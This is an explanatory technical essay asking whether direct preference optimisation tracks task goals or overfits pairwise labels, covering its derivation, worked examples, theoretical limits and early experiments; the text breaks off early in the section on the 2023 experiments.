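# Does direct preference optimisation follow the goal of a task, or overfit to pairwise labels?

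## What DPO does and what it is said to achieve

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers adopted DPO quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. He attributes most of its impact to the fact that it needs less computing power and far less code.

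A common argument for DPO is that the model learns directly from feedback, so training stays close to the objective of the task and the answers fit their context better. Others worry that the model overfits, learning accidental patterns in the pairwise labels that do not hold for new data.

The favourable claim about DPO has no obvious single source, but its parts appear in separate papers. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as using "direct human feedback" to match nuanced preferences. According to *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025), putting preference data straight into the optimisation aligns text closely with human judgements. This second claim is about human judgements, not the objective of a task.

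The closest thing to a named source for the claim that DPO improves contextual relevance, meaning how well an answer addresses the particular prompt, is weak. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 11,000 preference pairs and concluded that its answers had become more appropriate to their context. They based that conclusion on two prompts. One asked for a joke about programming, and they thought a joke about dark mode fitted better than one about nature having too many bugs. They also read the answers to 100 prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, and found no significant improvement. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.304 to 0.228 on those prompts, but this means little by itself because the measure can correlate poorly with what people prefer. The best evidence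 for the claim is a question that Yu and colleagues scored as a tie, which asked which government department the Met Office joined in July 2011. The trained model named a department, while the original model instead gave the year the Met Office was founded.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, warn that a single wrong label can drive the score DPO gives an answer up without limit, whereas a separate reward model usually keeps its scores within a range. But the standard reward model that Rafailov and colleagues describe ends in a linear layer, which has no upper bound either, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Still, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports the runaway scores as an empirical pattern. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization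 under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a related failure in both RLHF and DPO, called overoptimisation, in which training first improves the answers and then makes them worse as the learned reward drifts from the true objective.

### Objective, judgement, label and loss

The favourable claim combines four things that can differ from one another. In an invented example, a developer wants a model that summarises news reports faithfully. One report reads: "The council will close Mill Bridge in March if the county approves the money." The model writes two summaries, a cautious one ("The council may close Mill Bridge in March, depending on county money") and a confident one ("Mill Bridge will close in March").

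The task objective is what the developer wants, as judged by some measure independent of the training labels. In this example, the developer wants a summary that makes only claims the report supports, so the cautious summary meets the objective and the confident one does not.

The labeller's judgement is an opinion about which summary is better. It may track faithfulness, but a hurried reader could easily prefer the confident summary because it is short and definite. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), annotators compare answers on coherence, relevance and clarity, among other things, so their judgement mixes relevance with other qualities. People also disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model, the raters agreed on only 65% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Agreement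 rose to 87% when one set of summaries was much worse.

The dataset records each judgement as a single bit. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, point out that this omits the strength of the preference, so a pair in which one answer is toxic gets the same kind of label as a pair in which one answer is slightly better phrased. Often the label doesn't reflect a human judgement. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets a strong model now rates the outputs of other models. For two recent models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. In the recommendation system that *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes, language models acting as judges infer the label wherever users left no feedback.

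The last element is the loss, the number that training minimises. The task objective enters it only through the pairwise label. The formula, which is derived from RLHF, shows why.

### RLHF and the Bradley–Terry model

RLHF usually begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations. This model answers each prompt twice, and labellers choose between the answers. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

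$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, which is the same as making the observed labels as probable as possible.

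DPO uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If both summaries invent facts, the label still marks one as preferred, and the data doesn't record that neither was acceptable.

The second stage trains the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt, it goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

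$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy itself writes. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom give. The setting β (beta) controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

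### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and asks which policy would maximise it if the reward were known. There is an exact answer. Flip the sign of the objective, divide by β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the policy's answers. Now define a normalising term, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

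With $Z(x)$ in hand, the quantity to minimise turns into $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

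A smaller β lets the reward move the best policy further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces only the two bridge summaries, the cautious one 20% of the time and the confident one 80%, and the cautious one has a reward one point higher. The best policy then produces the cautious summary 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

The next step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

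$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it, which would be of little practical use if anyone had to compute $Z(x)$, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. With $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, this leaves

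$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* mistakenly says that DPO avoids depending on the Bradley–Terry model, which the survey's own derivation of DPO uses.

What remains is ordinary curve fitting. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That gives every answer an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss compares the two implicit rewards in each pair:

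$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$. This is the loss that trains the reward model in the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality, because for every reward function there is an implicit reward that gives the same preferences and the same best policy. Whether a real model trained on finite data reaches the same policy as it would under RLHF depends on further conditions, which the next section examines.

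### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket at the end sets the direction of the update, towards a higher probability for the preferred answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The weight sets how much the pair affects the update. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, exactly one half when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the preferred answer. The β in front scales the whole update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can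 make the language model degenerate.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the labeller chose the cautious bridge summary over the confident one. The reference model gives the confident summary a log-probability of −36 and the cautious one −40, so it is more likely to produce the confident one.

| | Log-probability, cautious (preferred) | Log-probability, confident (rejected) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
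| Before training | −40 | −36 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After one update | −39 | −37 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Much later | −28 | −54 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero whatever the raw probabilities. Every DPO run therefore starts at a loss of 0.693, the value for indifference between the two responses. The run by Yu and colleagues logged much worse losses, 4.95 at step 500 and 33.7 at step 4,500, which is another reason not to rely on their two prompts. After the update in the table, the cautious summary has an implicit reward of 0.1 × (−39 + 40) = 0.1 and the confident one has 0.1 × (−37 + 36) = −0.1. The margin is now 0.2, so the pair has slightly less effect on the next update.

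The model now ranks this pair correctly by the measure that DPO optimises, but it is still about seven times as likely to write the confident summary as the cautious one, down from about 55 times. This is possible because the margin measures change relative to the reference model. The margin also doesn't show how each summary's probability changed. If the log-probability of the cautious summary had fallen to −41 and that of the confident one to −39, the margin would also be 0.2, but the preferred answer would be less probable than at the start. This happens in real training, as a later section discusses.

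The loss in the last row is small, but it never reaches zero. Widening the margin on a pair with a fixed label therefore always lowers the loss a little more, which is why people worry about overfitting.

The DPO loss has no separate KL term. Instead, β limits drift from the reference model by setting how much the log-probability of the preferred response must shift relative to the rejected one to reach a given margin. A margin of 3 requires a relative shift of 30 when β is 0.1, but only 3 when β is 1, so with a larger β the gradient shrinks while the policy is still close to the reference model. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends a starting value around 1, although the training job in the same guide uses 0.1.

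Suppose the labeller was in a hurry and instead picked the unfaithful summary, "Mill Bridge will close in March." The loss before training is still 0.693 and the weight is still one half. The update is the same size but points the opposite way, so training makes the unfaithful summary more probable. The loss falls as it would with the correct label, and nothing in the calculation shows that the label is wrong.

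### What "direct" means

The "direct" in direct preference optimisation refers to the training procedure. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DPO's use of preference data "more direct" because the policy trains on the data without anyone first training a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as recasting alignment as a supervised learning problem. DPO still involves a reward. According to Lambert, it is learning a reward model at its core, stored in the policy's own probabilities, and people frequently misunderstand this.

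DPO also doesn't sample from the policy during training. It uses a fixed dataset of answers generated beforehand, possibly by a quite different model. This saves a great deal of computation, but no step of the training checks what the policy would write now. If the summariser starts inventing quotations halfway through training and no stored pair contains an invented quotation, the loss has no term for the habit. In RLHF, the reward model would score the new summaries, although its scores might be wrong. Developers can partly restore this check by collecting fresh pairs and running DPO again, and *Shape Your Feed* does run DPO on a recurring basis.

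DPO still does not optimise the task objective directly. For each pair, the loss uses a label and four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The developer's aim of faithful summaries can influence training only through which answer is labelled as preferred. According to OpenAI's guide, the model learns to replicate the preference patterns in the comparison data.

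DPO also has to learn contextual relevance from pairwise comparisons. The policy reads the prompt, so it can learn that a good answer to one question is a bad answer to another. But the loss only compares two answers to the same prompt, which *Relative Preference Optimization* treats as a limitation. These comparisons teach relevance when the preferred answer is more relevant than the rejected one. If the paired answers differ mainly in tone, the model has to learn mainly from tone.

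The demonstration in OpenAI's guide builds 500 preference pairs for a fictional company that wants an upbeat support assistant. For each pair, a model is told to write one reply as an "outrageously friendly" agent and the other tersely and without empathy, and the friendly reply is always labelled as preferred. In one example, a customer asks when a gadget will arrive. The preferred reply, full of exclamation marks and emojis, asks for an order number or an email address. The rejected reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status." If the company's goal is cheerfulness, the labels match it almost perfectly, and the claim that DPO follows the goal of a task is about as plausible as it can be. But DPO would train the same model on these pairs if the company instead wanted customers to find their parcels quickly, a goal to which the labels are almost irrelevant.

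## When the DPO loss recovers the goal behind the labels

The best argument that DPO follows a goal is Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under four conditions. A hidden reward must generate the labels through the Bradley–Terry model. The comparisons must be numerous enough to establish how often each answer beats every other answer. The policy must be able to represent any probability distribution over answers, and the reference model must give every answer a nonzero probability.

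One pair is enough to see how this works. Suppose the cautious bridge summary has a hidden reward one point above the confident one, so that 73% of a large group of labellers choose it. With $m$ for the margin, the average loss on the pair is

$$-0.73\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; 0.27\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

With a single fixed label, a wider margin always lowers the loss. Here, because 27% chose the confident summary, too wide a margin raises it. The loss is lowest at $m = 1$, where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.73, and this margin equals the true difference in reward. If the same holds for every pair, the implicit reward equals the hidden reward plus some constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, among all the rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. DPO therefore has only one optimal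 policy, the same one as RLHF.

Whether there are enough comparisons depends partly on which answers people compare. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, we can't tell from any number of labels whether A is better than C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true preference probabilities only for the kinds of pair that occur in the data. They also find that the fit needs fewer labels when the comparisons link the answers well.

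### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof concerns the reward behind the labels, which may not be the task objective. Developers can even satisfy the Bradley–Terry condition by construction without giving a thought to the objective. Pukdee and colleagues show that the condition holds automatically when one source writes all the preferred answers and another source independently writes all the rejected ones. The hidden reward is then

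$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is the probability that the preferred source writes the answer and $p_-$ the probability that the rejected source does. Put this reward into the formula for the best policy and the result is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_+/p_-)^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is itself the rejected source and β is 1, the best policy is an exact copy of the preferred source.

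The preference pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come close to this arrangement if nobody filters them afterwards, because the preferred answers come from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small one. The friendly and terse replies in OpenAI's demonstration also come close. On such data, DPO could meet every condition of the proof and learn to write like the large model or the friendly agent. Whether that serves the task depends on how good those answers were.

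The shared optimum is also a compromise between the reward and the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that it can still give the rejected answer more probability than the preferred one. In the bridge example, the reference model gives the confident summary a log-probability four points higher than the cautious one. The cautious summary's reward is one point higher, which shifts the log-probability gap by $1/\beta$ in its favour. At a β of 0.1 the shift is ten points, and the best policy strongly favours the cautious summary. At a β of 1 the shift is only one point, and the best policy still produces the confident summary about 20 times as often. The two summaries are equally likely at a β of 0.25.

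Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only when the RLHF optimum gives preferred answers the higher probability. This looks wrong under the conditions of the original proof. At a β of 1, the DPO loss in the example is lowest at a margin of 1, which leaves the confident summary 20 times as likely, exactly as RLHF does. Many developers would dislike this policy, but both methods arrive at it. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO starts with a weak gradient when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, but the weight on every pair starts at one half whatever the raw probabilities. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds to the RLHF objective a requirement that the policy give preferred answers the higher probability. That requirement is reasonable, but it changes the objective rather than fixing a flaw in the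 equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

Real language models don't meet the condition that the policy can represent any distribution. Such a policy would need a separate parameter for every possible answer to every prompt. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible answers, and a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

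Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Each setting of the policy's parameters implies a set of implicit rewards, so a limited policy can express only some rewards. If the true reward is among them, DPO finds it. Otherwise DPO finds the closest one it can express, by minimising

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

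Here $p^*$ is the true chance that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, $p_\theta$ is the chance implied by the policy's implicit rewards, and $n$ is the number of times labellers compared the pair. Mathematicians call this kind of fit a projection. The counts matter because a limited policy has to get some pairs wrong, and errors on pairs that labellers seldom compared add the least to the loss.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 1. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Raising the probability of answer 1 relative to answer 3 therefore lowers that of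 answer 2 relative to answer 3 by the same factor.

If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, whose true rewards differ by 1, the loss is lowest when βθ is close to 1. The policy then predicts those comparisons almost perfectly, but it gives the best answer less probability than before. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between answers 1 and 2, the implicit rewards must differ by −1, so 2βθ tends to −1 and the policy improves. The outcomes at β = 2 are as follows.

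| Comparisons in the data | βθ | Probability of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| Almost all between 1 and 3 | 1 | 51%, 19%, 31% | 0.88 |
| Almost all between 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 25%, 42%, 33% | 1.09 |
| Almost all between 2 and 3 | −2 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 27%, 41%, 33% | 1.08 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.67 | 23%, 45%, 32% | 1.13 |

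The policy trained mostly on answers 2 and 3 has the highest mean reward, but it moves so far from the untrained policy that its KL penalty exceeds its gain in reward. It therefore scores worse than the untrained policy on the RLHF objective.

The failure in this example comes entirely from combining a limited policy with a lopsided choice of pairs. The comparisons are unlimited and all generated by the true reward, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the reference model covers every answer equally. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of answers 1 and 3 outnumber those of each other pair by at least about 3.6 to 1.

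RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 correctly. The policy is just as limited, but RLHF trains it to maximise the average reward of its answers minus the KL penalty. The reference model has a mean reward of 1 and no KL penalty, so the optimal policy can't have a mean reward below 1. Once the reward is known, it no longer matters how often labellers compared each pair.

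In practice the reward model is also a limited network, so the result of Pukdee and colleagues on Bradley–Terry fitting applies to it too. It learns the closest reward it can express, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Which method does better then depends on which of the two networks is more restrictive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on the type of misspecification, though its experiments used only small models.

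It is hard to say how much this matters for a large language model. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for linear approximations to work, while many DPO runs use a β of about 0.1. A policy with one parameter is also an extreme case. I expect the harm to be milder with billions of parameters, which make it easier to adjust the probabilities of different answers separately, but the proof of equivalence doesn't guarantee this.

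### How AuxDPO tries to repair the fit

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These auxiliary variables help fit the labels during training, and the finished policy doesn't use them.

Without a restriction, the auxiliary variables could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

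$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make an answer more likely. When the average is zero, adding δ to the reward doesn't change the policy that RLHF chooses, at least near the reference model. The auxiliary variables can absorb only the parts of the reward that don't affect which policy RLHF chooses from this class.

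In the three-answer example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the requirement is that answers 1 and 2 have the same δ. The true rewards then split exactly:

$$(1,\;2,\;0) \;=\; \underbrace{(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)}_{\text{implicit reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1.5,\;1.5,\;0)}_{\delta}$$

Every comparison now fits perfectly at a βθ of −0.5, so the result doesn't depend on which pair labellers compared most often. At a β of 2, the mean reward is 1.09, slightly below the 1.13 that RLHF reaches, because the requirement on δ is only approximately right at a finite β.

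The argument is less secure for large models. Gopalan and colleagues note that the training data contains far fewer answers than a large model has parameters. If the gradients for those answers are linearly independent, the only auxiliary variables that satisfy the requirement on the data are zeros, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, their implementation replaces the requirement with a penalty on each batch and keeps the auxiliary variables from shrinking to zero. Any improvement at that scale comes from this softened version, which the theorem doesn't cover.

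The experiments give some support to the idea that limited policies are the problem. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of a model they trained, from all of its layers down to only the last layer or a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Averaged over 20 random seeds, AuxDPO clearly beat DPO in the most restricted settings, as the theory would predict. It also often beat DPO when every layer was trained, including on benchmarks unlike the training data, which a later section covers. But the experiments measured how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, so they show better ranking of existing answers and give little evidence about what the model writes.

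### Preferences that no score can represent

A larger policy would cure the three-answer example. It can't help when the preferences themselves do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 70% of the time. The ranking is clear, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages. In that model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, and 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.847. If A leads B and B leads C by that amount, A leads C by 1.694, so labellers would choose A over C about 84% of the time rather than 70%.

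Preferences can easily violate the Bradley–Terry model even when all labellers judge by the same standard. For example, labellers might misjudge three comparisons in ten regardless of how far apart the answers are in quality, whereas the model requires mistakes to become rarer as the gap widens.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Write $f^*(y,y')$ for the log-odds that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$, and add the log-odds around a triangle of answers:

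$$f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)$$

If the log-odds are differences between scores, each score appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over randomly chosen triples of answers. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

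DPO again fits the labels as closely as it can. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, it predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 76% of the time. Each prediction is off by six percentage points, but the order is still A, then B, then C.

No ranking can match preferences that form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where labellers prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, DPO minimises its loss by giving all three answers the same implicit reward, which leaves the reference model unchanged. If the data contains almost no comparisons of the third answer with the first, DPO fits the other two pairs and predicts that the first beats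 the third 80% of the time, although labellers prefer the third two-thirds of the time.

A better network does not change this. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss, the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest loss any predictor of the labels could achieve. For a network with bounded scores trained on a finite dataset, the bound has one part for the network's limits, one for the finite number of labels, and one proportional to triangle-curl. A larger network shrinks the first part, although it may need more data, but does not change the triangle-curl part. They also prove that the loss cannot fall below a value proportional to triangle-curl, provided that no preference is close to certain. Near-certain preferences cause a different problem, which a later section covers.

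Nobody yet seems to know how large triangle-curl is in the datasets that developers use. Wills and colleagues leave finding a practical way to estimate it to future work. Their theory establishes that the obstacle exists, but not whether it noticeably harms a typical DPO run.

### Pooling labellers who disagree

A group's preferences can be circular even when each labeller's ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank their options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses this old voting paradox to show that no reward model can capture the group's preferences, even if it only has to get the order right.

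Dong and colleagues add that the problem depends on which differences between answers a model can detect. A crude model that can't distinguish two answers must score them equally, so it misses real preferences along with some circular ones. More detailed features help the model capture more real preferences, but they also expose more disagreement that no score can fit. They prove a version of this result for DPO and find the same pattern in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, where total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

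Adding features that only supply more detail can't worsen the best achievable fit to preferences, because a model doesn't have to use them. Where the total error rose in the experiments, the likely reason is the way the scores were fitted. With richer features, a larger share of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people.

Pooling can keep DPO from recovering the goal even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a personal utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley–Terry model. The developer's goal is high average utility. A setting, here called $k$, controls how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

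Suppose $k = 5$ and a fifth of the users are engineers. Engineers get a utility of 1 from a technical answer and 0 from a plain one. Everyone else gets 0.1 from the plain answer and 0 from the technical one. The average utility is 0.20 for the technical answer and 0.08 for the plain one. Engineers choose the technical answer 99% of the time and the others choose the plain one 62% of the time, so the pooled labels split 50–50. Pairwise labels don't record how strongly each user prefers an answer, so the two answers look equally good in the data even though the technical one has two and a half times the average utility.

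No training method can fully avoid this. Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. If each user labels only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least about $k/2$. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this model, do worse. Their distortion is at least about $k$ when the policy is free to move away from the reference model, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy must stay close to it.

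Like the three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues, the exponential case depends on which pairs labellers compare. The following numbers illustrate the construction, again with $k = 5$.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating Z | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

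X is worth more than six times as much as Y on average, and users choose it over Y in 71% of direct comparisons. But suppose that almost every comparison involves Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, because a few users like Y very much, so the fitted reward ranks Y above X. This would be harmless if the policy could write Z. If the reference model almost never writes Z, however, a strict limit on the KL divergence prevents the policy from writing it often, and the policy puts nearly all its probability on Y.

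Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, doesn't fit scores but looks for a policy that wins at least half of its pairwise comparisons against any other policy within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds about $k/2$, the lowest any method can guarantee when each user labels one pair. These are all worst cases, and the exponential one relies on labellers comparing answers very different from those the reference model writes. It is not known whether RLHF and DPO can fail as badly when the pairs come from the reference model itself. A proof that they can't would reassure developers who collect pairs from their own model.

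### Contextual preference accuracy

A low DPO loss does guarantee something, even without the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues express it through contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training has shifted the balance between two answers towards the one the labeller preferred. This is label accuracy measured over the whole population of comparisons, with half credit for ties. If $P$ is the policy's accuracy, $P^*$ the highest possible accuracy, $\mathcal{L}$ the DPO loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, then

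$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

As the excess loss approaches zero, accuracy must approach its maximum, which is usually below 100% because labellers disagree. If labellers split 70–30 on every pair, even a perfect predictor matches only 70% of the labels.

The bound can be loose. In the example where labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, the closest Bradley–Terry fit has an excess loss of about 0.008. The bound then allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 13 percentage points, but DPO ranks all three pairs correctly, so the shortfall is zero. The bound is also hard to use on a real training run because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown. For 70–30 preferences it is 0.611, so a loss of 0.62 would be close to perfect, even though it is not far below the 0.693 at which every run begins.

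The measure is "contextual" only in the sense that the preference is conditional on the prompt, meaning that labellers compare two answers to the same question. This does not support the claim about contextual relevance, because if labellers prefer the more cheerful answer to the more relevant one, a policy that becomes more cheerful scores well. Wills and colleagues do not treat the measure as a test of answer quality, and they note that both answers in a pair can lose probability while the accuracy is perfect. Accuracy can also be perfect when the model's behaviour has barely changed, as with the bridge summariser after its first update.

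## Results on tasks whose goal can be measured

The best evidence that DPO follows the goal of a task comes from experiments that measure success by something other than the training labels. If the same judge labels the pairs and scores the trained model, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the judge's preferences. Published studies vary a lot in how well they separate labelling from scoring.

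### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, using models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2-large continued the opening of a film review, and the goal was a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred, and the same classifier then scored the trained models. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest sentiment score at every distance from the reference model. It beat even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores.

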